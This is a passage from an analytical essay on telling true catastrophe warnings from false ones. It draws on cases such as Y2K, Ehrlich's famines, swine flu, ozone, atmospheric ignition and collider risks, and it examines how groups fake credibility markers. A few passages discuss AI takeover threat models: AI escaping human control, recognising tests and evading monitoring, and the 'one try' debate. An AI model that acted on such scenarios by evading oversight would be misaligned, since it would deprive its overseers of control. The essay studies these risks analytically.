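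| New Orleans | Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city in August 2005 | Yes | 9 of 12 |
| Pandemic | COVID-19 killed millions of people from 2020 | Yes | 10 of 14 |
| Year 2000 | Few serious failures, even where people had done little | Mostly no | 10 of 14 |
| Famine | Famines killed millions in the 1970s, but not hundreds of millions | No | 9 of 14 |
| Swine flu | The strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter | No | 9 of 14 |
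| Camping | Nothing happened | No | 2 of 14 |

The markers easily pick out Camping. They do much worse at separating the true warnings from the false ones among the other six. Apart from the ozone warning, the true ones scored 71% and 75% of the available points, and the false ones scored between 64% and 71%. Changing one or two grades would erase that difference.

This makes sense if the markers mostly measure how carefully people reached and stated a belief, since careful people can still be wrong. Ehrlich was a Stanford professor, and his mechanism had only a few steps: the population was doubling every few decades, farmers could not raise harvests as fast, and poor countries could not afford to import the difference. He made predictions specific enough to fail, and he lived by his own advice. But he was wrong about harvests. Plant breeders had already brought high-yielding wheat to India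 when his book came out, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

Asking which experts had endorsed each step of Ehrlich's forecast would have helped. He had studied butterflies, so he knew a great deal about how animal populations grow and much less about wheat. Checking whether the forecast changed with the evidence would also have helped, because later editions of his book gave the famines more time to arrive even though India's harvests were a reason to doubt that they would.

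The warning about New Orleans came true even though part of its mechanism was wrong. Planners mainly expected a storm surge to flow over the levees, but in 2005 several floodwalls gave way before the water reached their tops because engineers had designed them badly. Planners had also expected tens of thousands of deaths, and Katrina killed far fewer. A rule that required an accurate death toll would have rejected this warning.

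### Which markers helped

All three true warnings met the markers for causal mechanism, expert endorsement and separation from group identity, and only one of the three false warnings met each of them. Two of the false warnings met the marker for willingness to bet, as did Camping's followers, but none of the true warnings did. The remaining markers show no clear pattern.

On these figures, the likelihood ratio for expert endorsement is 3, because 100% of the true warnings met that marker and 33% of the false ones did. This ratio changes too much with a single grade to count as a measurement. It would be 1.5 if one more false warning had met the marker, and infinite if none had.

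Luck could also produce the pattern. Suppose a marker has no connection to whether a warning is true, and four of the six warnings happen to meet it. There are 15 ways to choose the four, and 3 of those include all three true warnings. So a marker like this would look this good one time in five, and with seven markers, one or two might well do so. If 80% of true warnings and 60% of false ones had some feature, a researcher would need about 80 of each to detect the difference reliably.

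Counting expert endorsement in favour of the pandemic warnings has a more specific problem. Well-informed people told Clarke and Eddy that the world was badly unprepared, but Bayesian Investor says he would expect to hear such complaints however well the authorities were doing. If so, the complaints have a likelihood ratio near 1 and are little evidence that the world was unprepared, even though they came from the right experts and a pandemic followed.

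Checking whether a warning's predictions came true before the disaster was due may be more useful than checking whether it made any. The ozone warning implied that the stratosphere contained chlorine monoxide, and researchers found it there in 1976. Evidence against all three false warnings also appeared early. India's harvests rose, contrary to the famine warning. British researchers gave swine flu to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Tests on computer chips counted against the year-2000 warning.

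Before the date change, an article in The New York Review of Books put the number of chips in medical devices, factory controls and other equipment at about 50 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of such chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 implied a failure rate of 0.001%. For 50 billion chips, that rate means 500,000 failures, compared with at least a billion under the earlier forecasts.

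Early results can mislead as well. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A reader who followed the evidence in 1984 would have become less worried, a year before scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. The 1984 estimate left out reactions on polar cloud particles because nobody had identified those reactions yet.

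### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

A self-defeating warning prompts the action that prevents the disaster, and so looks mistaken afterwards. Anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that their warning was self-defeating. That claim is easy to reject for swine flu, because only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme, and the virus did not reappear in other countries either. Ehrlich's book did not produce the new wheat either, since the wheat was already in Indian fields before he published it.

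The year-2000 problem is harder to judge because people did so much to fix it. Governments and businesses in the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates for the whole world run to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee concluded that the money had been well spent, but John Quiggin, an economist who had called the problem overstated before the date, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that most of the money had been wasted.

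The useful evidence on whether the Y2K bug was dangerous comes from places that did little to prepare, since both sides expected a quiet New Year in America. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprepared country had a 10% chance of a quiet New Year if the bug was dangerous and a 95% chance if it was not. A quiet New Year there would then multiply the odds that the bug was not dangerous by 9.5.

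Italy was the usual example of a country that was slow to prepare. Its official body for the millennium bug first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. Little went wrong in any of these countries.

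The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body that national coordinators had set up under the United Nations, compared 50 countries by what they spent, adjusted for how many automated systems they had. The figures ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the results were much the same everywhere. The Center and the Senate committee offered several explanations that would save the warning:

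- Repairs became much cheaper. In 1996 experts estimated $1 to $2 for each line of business software and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Countries that started late could do the same work for less.
- Late starters also learned from others which equipment was safe, so they did not have to test everything.
- Some organisations simply set their clocks back or switched to manual operation for the night.
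- People hid their failures. Official reports from 32 countries listed no incidents at all, though reliable news services had reported some there. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, as Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports.

These explanations have some force. If they raise the chance of a quiet New Year in a dangerous world from 10% to 50%, then a quiet New Year shifts the odds against the danger having been real by a factor of less than two, instead of more than nine.

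Quiggin has good answers to some of them. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each had to be checked, a country could not have borrowed the solution from America in a few months. If it could, Australia should have waited and done the same. Nor was Italy too backward to be at risk, because the faults were supposed to be worst in old mainframe software. His best evidence is that many small businesses and schools in the countries that spent heavily had made no repairs, and they reopened in January with few problems. Comparing organizations within countries avoids most of the arguments about national differences, though a school has less to lose from a fault than a bank.

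A survey from before the date change supports him. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, helped check the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at his university. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), dated 11 December 1999, he reported that none of the faults found so far would have seriously affected the university's work, even if ignored until January. Some equipment did need patches, and the university replaced several radiation counters and burglar alarms, but most of the rest needed only a date reset. He thought the returns, if anything, exaggerated the problem, since one department had tried to claim a new microwave oven for its staff room.

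Anderson also knew of a case where the danger was real. In 1986 his boss at a bank noticed that the new accounting system used two-digit dates and would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers refused to change course, and the boss resigned. The bank eventually had to spend a fortune on the fault he had described. So the millennium bug warning was right about some large financial systems and wrong about lifts, power stations and the end of civilisation, and grading it as a single claim hides that difference.

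### Why few people changed their minds

Anderson himself did well on the marker for updating. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove, partly because he feared the bug might cause chaos. In July 1998 he gave these rough probabilities for Britain:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours | 5% |
| Lesser disruption, such as local failures of utilities | 15% |
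| Indirect harm from business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

The outcome he had given a 20% chance occurred. By then, he had lowered his estimate of the danger because of his own survey.

People had predicted computer failures for 1 January and 9 September 1999, and both days passed quietly. Quiggin says this had no influence on how seriously officials took the Y2K problem. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, he argues, the best forecast was that none would fail in 2000 either.

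Other forecasts were so broad that almost any outcome would have fitted them, which left nothing to revise. In June 1998, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Bennett said he did not know whether the Year 2000 problem would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession.

Quiggin attributes the caution to how managers would be credited and blamed. A manager who proposed fixing faults only as they appeared would get little credit for the savings if all went well, and would be blamed if anything broke. A manager who paid for full repairs was safe either way, because an uneventful January would look like success. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but kept quiet because he needed his superiors to stay worried enough to support his work. An outsider cannot tell such an endorsement from a sincere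 one.

Quiggin's *Y2K* observes that hardly anybody had changed their mind twenty-five years later. He blames the lack of evaluation. The Australian government's programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the final report on it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined the common criticism that precautionary regulation produces a stream of false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against reviews by scientific bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which Hansen and Tickner set at 67%, that the risk was not there.

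Their list of cases breaks down like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
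| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the belief that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer in people, fears about the safety of irradiated food, and an American decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease was as severe as in 1970. The destruction of the ozone layer is also on the list of 88 because a 1994 book had dismissed it, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

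They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. The figures support the narrower claim that critics who call a danger imaginary are often wrong, since at least 28 of the 88 dangers they dismissed were real by this count. But 4 out of 88 is not the share of warnings that turn out to be false.

The definition counts only false alarms that led to mistaken regulation. The false claim that a vaccine caused autism frightened many parents, but it does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases affect the share of false alarms even more. Without them, false alarms make up 4 of the 32 cases that are clearly real or false, or about 13%. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%.

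The grading may also be biased toward calling risks real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier article on the same 88 cases, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argued that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. In one of his examples, the researchers had treated an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was a real danger. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

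The main limit on the result is how Hansen and Tickner found their cases. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, so the list holds warnings prominent enough to draw criticism. It would miss false alarms that were quickly forgotten and true warnings that no critic attacked. The list also covers only health and the environment, which leaves out Ehrlich, the year-2000 problem and all prophets. And Hansen and Tickner did not collect missed warnings in the same way, so they can't compare the number of missed warnings with the number of false alarms.

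They also found that the four false alarms had little in common in when and why people believed them, which makes it less likely that a checklist would catch false warnings. Regulators acted on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. A grader at the time would have rated that warning highly on its mechanism and its experts, and nobody then knew that the way saccharin harmed rats would not apply to people.

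Acting on a false alarm can also be reasonable. The 1976 vaccination programme was expected to cost $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Counting only money, the programme was worth trying if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%, assuming the vaccine would have prevented all of that loss, or about 7% if it would have prevented half. The calculation leaves out the 33,000 Americans who died in the 1968 pandemic, which would strengthen the case for vaccinating. It also leaves out the vaccine's harm, which nobody expected. By mid-December officials had 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

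## Judging warnings about events that can happen only once

People survived floods, flu and ozone loss, and could check afterwards whether the warnings had been right. An event that can happen only once has no precedent and would leave no chance to learn from it. People who warn of human extinction therefore complain that sceptics set an impossible standard when they ask for a record of successful predictions.

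No warning about an event that can happen only once has a precedent, whether the warning is true or false. The lack of a precedent therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. A reader who rejects every warning without a precedent will never accept a false alarm about extinction, but will also reject every true warning of it.

The opposite worry is that without this demand, we would have to take any imagined catastrophe seriously. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the extreme example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

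Asking for a mechanism does not rule out a warning from someone who makes one up and says so many lives are at stake that even a tiny probability requires us to act. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a bigger disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, and it answers this objection by saying that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but nobody has a tested method for producing those probabilities.

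Sagan (1983), an astronomer writing about the climatic effects of nuclear war, thought apocalyptic predictions needed higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. High stakes are a reason to check a warning more thoroughly, but also to take precautions before the checking is finished.

### What survivors can see

Humanity's long survival looks like good evidence that extinction is unlikely. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can find an extinction in their own past. Take 1,000 planets like Earth. Each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some past period, and its people had a 10% chance of surviving one:

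- 500 planets had no eruption, and their people are alive;
- 500 had an eruption, and people survived on 50 of them;
- 550 planets therefore have living people, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, had an eruption.

Suppose each planet has a 1 in 2 chance of a huge eruption, and its inhabitants have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. Only 1 in 11 of the planets that still have inhabitants would have had an eruption, so inhabitants who used that rate would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, they would find no past eruptions, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical rates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

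Thomas (2024) thinks this is a mistake in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors on dangerous planets see unusually few eruptions, but points out that dangerous planets have few survivors. Suppose a million planets have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and another million have a 1 in 11 chance. Jack lives on one of these planets and knows only that it has had one eruption in 11 periods, which people survived. About 540 of the dangerous planets have that history, compared with about 38,600 of the calmer ones. Jack should therefore think he is about 72 times as likely to live on a calmer planet as on a dangerous one. On the calmer planets, the true chance of an eruption matches the rate he observed.

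Thomas has the better argument, although he admits that one of his assumptions, about how to reason as one observer among many, is controversial. Long survival is evidence about dangers that have been present all along. In a calculation he discusses, humans' survival for roughly 200,000 years is a million times stronger evidence for an extinction rate from natural causes of about 1 in 100 million a year than for a rate of 1 in 14,000.

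Humanity has survived volcanoes for 200,000 years, which is good evidence about the risk from volcanoes but almost none about the risk from machines that nobody has built yet. Similarly, the long list of failed doomsday prophecies is a reason to start with a low probability for any new warning, but it can't show whether a new mechanism would work.

### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the atomic bomb they were building might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at very high temperatures nitrogen nuclei can react with one another and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to react too, the reaction could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept "the slavery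 of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

The physicists Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report. Some accounts place it before the first bomb test, but the test was in July 1945. They reasoned as follows:

1. The fire can spread only if the reacting nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.
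2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed a very high rate. They did the same wherever else they were unsure.
3. Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Near the highest temperatures they considered, however, the losses were less than three times the gains.
4. Only a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius could hold enough of the energy to keep the reaction going. Heating one would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of its energy went into the air.
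5. In a fire that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would put the fire out within a few hundred metres.

In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air. Nobody had ever seen an atmosphere burn, but they could still compare how fast the reaction would release energy with how fast the burning region would lose it. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and called further work "highly desirable".

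### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Before two large ones opened, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, people raised three fears:

- The collisions might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.
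- They might tip empty space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.
- They might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with much more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon and the stars are still there, which suggests that similar collisions in a collider are harmless.

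Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for collisions in a collider. Anything dangerous they made would probably fly off at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave it moving slowly enough to do damage. A 1999 analysis therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions made dangerous strange matter, magnetic fields would slow it, forming stars would absorb it, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The analysis put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

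In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this by using the Earth's age relative to other planets, and estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues think the objection exposed a real flaw, which had gone unnoticed while the RHIC ran for five years. Thomas's argument implies that the original reasoning on this point was sound, so the example is less clear than Ord and colleagues suggest.

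The 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, relied on three lines of defence:

1. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would be dangerous in a collider but harmless when cosmic rays made them only if they could quickly shed their electric charge. Black holes that cannot evaporate probably cannot do that either.
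3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

For the collider to be dangerous, all three defences would have to fail.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Mangano has spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. A calculated risk is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The overall probability is

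P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying those two chances gives 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The 1999 analysis had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts make mistakes even when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded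 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium in the bomb. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A second, independent argument greatly lowers the estimated risk. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the overall estimate falls to about 2 in a billion. The three defences against black holes are therefore stronger together than any one of them, provided they do not share a mistake.

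The weak point in this reasoning is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. A mistake in a safety calculation isn't evidence that the danger exists, so the chance may be far below 1 in 1,000. But a lower figure needs a separate argument, because the original calculation can't support it.

### What to check instead

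The atmosphere and collider cases suggest how to replace the demand for a precedent. A reader can ask whether researchers have tested the components of the disaster, whether there have been earlier or smaller instances, and what else must happen or be true if the warning is right:

| Warning | Components | Earlier or smaller instances | What else must happen or be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb ignites the air | How fast hot air gains and loses energy | Nuclear reactions in laboratories | Some pocket of hot air gains energy faster than it loses it |
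| A collider destroys the Earth | Theories tested at lower energies | Cosmic rays striking the Moon and stars | Old, dense stars are missing from the sky |
| AI escapes human control | Whether systems can recognise tests and evade monitoring | Agents that break into other organisations | Safety methods stop working as systems become more capable |
| Camping's Rapture | None | None | Nothing before the day |

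Camping's prophecy fails every check, so the checks can rule out some warnings even without demanding a precedent. The other warnings in the table deserve investigation, and investigators found strong evidence against the first two.

These checks seldom produce a precise probability. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson (2024), *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard, Rowe and Fox review the methods that researchers use for unprecedented dangers. One method is to multiply the probabilities of steps that have happened before. Two sets of researchers used it to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, an infection in the laboratory followed by a failure to contain it, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

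Forecasters can also extrapolate from small disasters to large ones, which assumes that both follow the same pattern. Near misses can provide evidence too. An asteroid strike with a yearly probability of 0.4% has about a 67% chance of not happening in a century, so a century without one is weak evidence of safety. Counting the asteroids of that size that pass close to the Earth gives a better estimate of the risk. For AI, the equivalent is counting incidents in which a system evades control and people regain it.

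### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with a powerful AI because of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, engineers can still test their methods, and an AI is too weak to kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After the gap, the AI would succeed if it tried.

In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that people can easily switch off and AI that could take over the world. They expect a middle stage in which AI resembles Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter. After many generations the enhanced humans could defeat everybody else, but there would have been plenty of time to notice and correct problems.

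Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow AI progress would hardly help. If you tried to enslave dragons, they write, the adults would roast you however quickly they had grown up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

The two sides disagree about how long the middle stage will last and whether its lessons will still apply afterwards. If they don't, a long middle stage is of little use. American scientists had been testing nuclear bombs for almost nine years before Castle Bravo and still did not foresee the lithium's effect. They survived the mistake and corrected it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar surprise in a system that would not allow a correction.

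The genetic engineering example also depends on speed. A human generation takes decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. If AI soon automates AI research, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, the middle stage could be short even without a sudden jump.

People can check whether the lessons carry over as each new generation of AI appears. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares thought a safety method had a 50% chance of failing on each generation, and Barnett and colleagues thought it had a 10% chance. Barnett and colleagues would give the method a 59% chance of holding for five generations, and Yudkowsky and Soares would give it about 3%. If it did hold, the odds would shift towards Barnett and colleagues by a factor of 19. If Yudkowsky and Soares instead expected no failure until an AI could win, five successes would hardly count against their view. But they would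 have to support it with experiments on its components, such as whether a system that can recognise a test behaves well only while it is being watched.

The possibility that an argument is flawed also counts against estimates close to 100%. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the argument for inevitable extinction is sound. They put the chance of disaster at 99% if it is sound and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should be about 72%. Someone else might be 70% sure of the argument that there will be a long middle stage in which mistakes can be corrected. If they put the risk at 1% if that argument is sound and 30% if it isn't, their overall estimate should be almost 10%.

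## How the markers can be imitated

A group that wants its warning believed can learn that readers look for expert names or careful numbers, and can supply them whether or not its claim is sound. As more false warnings include these markers, the markers become weaker evidence that a warning is justified.

Take 1,000 warnings again, of which 50 are true, and a marker that 40 of the true ones show. Suppose the only thing that changes is how many of the 950 false ones show it:

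| Share of false warnings with the marker | False warnings with the marker | Chance that a warning with the marker is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 17.4% |
| 40% | 380 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 570 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 760 | 5% |

As the share of false warnings that show the marker rises from 20% to 60%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3. At 80%, the marker no longer helps readers tell true warnings from false ones. Its absence may still help them reject warnings if true warnings change too. If all 50 true warnings showed the marker, along with 60% of the false ones, a warning with it would have an 8% chance of being true, and a warning without it would have no chance.

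A marker is more reliable when it is harder for a false warner to show than for a true one. Four groups found easy ways to show markers that looked hard to show. All four were disputing a danger or an established theory, but people raising a false alarm could use the same methods.

### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist at a small institute in Oregon, mailed scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming, and about 15,000 people had signed it by April. Its supporters used the signatures to compete on one marker, expert agreement. Capitalism Magazine's *More Than 15,000 Scientists Protest Kyoto Accord* (1998) contrasted this "freely expressed vote" with the supposed consensus of 2,500 climate scientists on the other side.

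The mailing also borrowed the authority of the National Academy of Sciences. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the Academy, wrote the covering letter, and the enclosed manuscript looked almost exactly like an article from the Academy's journal. The Academy's council said in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) that neither the Academy's journal nor any other peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript. It also said the petition did not reflect the Academy's expert reports, one of which had called for prompt action on warming.

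Robinson admitted that he had made little attempt to verify the credentials of the petition's signers and had done no direct research on warming, according to The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998). Environmental groups found "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of one of the Spice Girls, on the list. Robinson said that pranksters had duped him, but the prank showed that he had no reliable way to filter out fake names.

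The genuine names were also less impressive than the total. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* reports that the list had grown to 31,487 names by 2016. A bachelor's degree in a suitable science was enough to sign, and only 12% of signers had a degree in earth, environmental or atmospheric science. In 2001 the magazine *Scientific American* took a sample of 30 signers who claimed a PhD in climate science and managed to identify 26:

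- eleven still agreed with the petition, of whom one was an active climate researcher and two others had relevant expertise;
- six would no longer sign;
- three did not remember the petition;
- five did not reply, and one had died.

A petition also leaves out everyone who read it and didn't sign. AI Impacts reported how many researchers it had invited to its surveys and how many answered, so readers could see how many hadn't responded. Another approach is to start from the experts, as in a study described by Scientific American that ranked climate researchers by how many papers they had published on the subject. Researchers unconvinced that humans were warming the planet made up 2.5% of the top 200. This kind of ranking is harder to imitate than a petition, because a group can collect signatures in a few weeks but can't produce hundreds of climate papers in that time.

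Robinson's institute sent out another mass mailing in 2007. This time the enclosed paper had appeared in a physicians' journal, according to EBSCO's *Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine (OISM)*, so the institute could answer the complaint that no journal had published it. But physicians' journals are an unusual place to publish climate research.

### A panel with one more letter

The Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC) took its name from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank, released the NIPCC's 880-page report in 2009. A Heartland employee announced it as a rebuttal of the UN panel in *The Nongovernmental Report on Global Warming*, an article in The American Spectator. A later report included a "Summary for Policymakers", the same title the UN panel uses. Heartland mailed that report to schoolteachers,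 many of whom had little time or training to compare the two bodies.

The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, compared Heartland's report with the UN panel's. According to NCSE's *Alternative Reality*, a handful of well-known sceptics were paid to write Heartland's report. The UN panel's report had 259 unpaid authors from 39 countries and more than 600 reviewers and contributors. NCSE is an opponent of Heartland, and neither payment nor a small team makes a report wrong. The more serious problem is that Heartland picked authors who already agreed. The UN panel is supposed to mix viewpoints in each author team, and governments that dislike its findings can object to its summary.

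Heartland called its panel a "Red Team" facing the UN's "Green Team". NCSE goes too far in objecting that science does not work by setting teams against each other, because a team that looks for mistakes can be very useful. But it has to be free to report that it found none. A red team that exists to rebut a conclusion lacks that freedom, so its disagreement is not evidence against the conclusion until somebody checks its arguments.

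Heartland openly sponsored the panel, so the imitation worked only on people who read the name quickly.

In 2012 the Cato Institute, another think tank, went further and copied the layout of a US government report on climate change, down to the chapter titles, fonts and footnotes, and called the result an "addendum". Scientific American's *Fake Addendum by Contrarian Group Tries to Undo U.S. Government Climate Report* compares the covers. The government's cover had a graph of global temperatures from 1900 to 2008, while Cato's had one of American temperatures from 1991 to 2010, a period too short to show much of a trend.

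Patrick Michaels, who edited Cato's version, said he wanted to show how selective the original was. He had sent the government 170 pages of comments on its draft and thought 60 days was too short to review it. His complaint about the deadline may have been fair, but Cato could have raised it without making its report look like the government's.

### A target of one hundred articles

Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. The Discovery Institute promotes it. The institute's Wedge Document, a plan from the late 1990s, set a target of 100 scientific, academic and technical articles in five years. NCSE's *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* quotes the plan's warning that without solid research the project would be "just another attempt to indoctrinate instead of persuade".

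In 2004 Stephen Meyer, who directed the institute's programme on the subject, published an article in the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*. WORLD's *Unfashionable genes* said that critics could no longer dismiss the movement by claiming such articles could not pass peer review. But in *Meyer's Hopeless Monster*, Gishlick, Matzke and Elsberry (2004) pointed out that Meyer's article was a review article collecting the movement's existing arguments.

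The society that owned the journal soon disowned the article. It said that the editor, Richard Sternberg, had handled the whole review himself, without any of the associate editors (NCSE, *BSW Strengthens Statement Repudiating Meyer Paper*). The article was also far from the journal's usual subject, the classification of species. Sternberg insisted that he had followed procedure, but the journal's instructions to authors promised review by associate editors as well as referees (NCSE, *BSW repudiates Meyer*).

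In 2005 a federal court examined the movement's other publications in a case about a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design. An expert report by William Dembski, one of the movement's leading figures, listed ten peer-reviewed articles in favour of intelligent design, but the court found that no peer-reviewed research supported it. The opinion, which appears in TalkOrigins Archive's *E. Application of the Endorsement Test to the ID Policy (Continued)*, shows how two sides can disagree about whether a published paper counts as support.

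Two scientists in the intelligent design movement cited an article on protein evolution that one of them, Michael Behe, had co-written. The article never mentioned intelligent design. Under cross-examination, Behe admitted that the study had not ruled out many known mechanisms of evolution, and that with a realistic population size it might even support evolution. Asking what a paper's author will concede about it is a far better check than counting papers.

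A lack of publications is weaker evidence if editors refuse a topic, as supporters could say biology journals did. The society did announce that its journal would not discuss the subject again. But the movement's scientists could run experiments without an editor's approval. Behe and a colleague had proposed testing their idea by growing bacteria to see whether a flagellum, the whip-like tail some bacteria swim with, would evolve. The court found that neither they nor anyone else had run the test.

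### The cheapest fake for each marker

The same approach works on the other markers:

| Marker | Cheapest fake | A check that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | A detailed model whose inputs are guesses | Vary each input over its plausible range, and ask which ones somebody measured |
| Testable predictions | Predictions that any outcome would satisfy | A dated and complete list, with a probability for each item |
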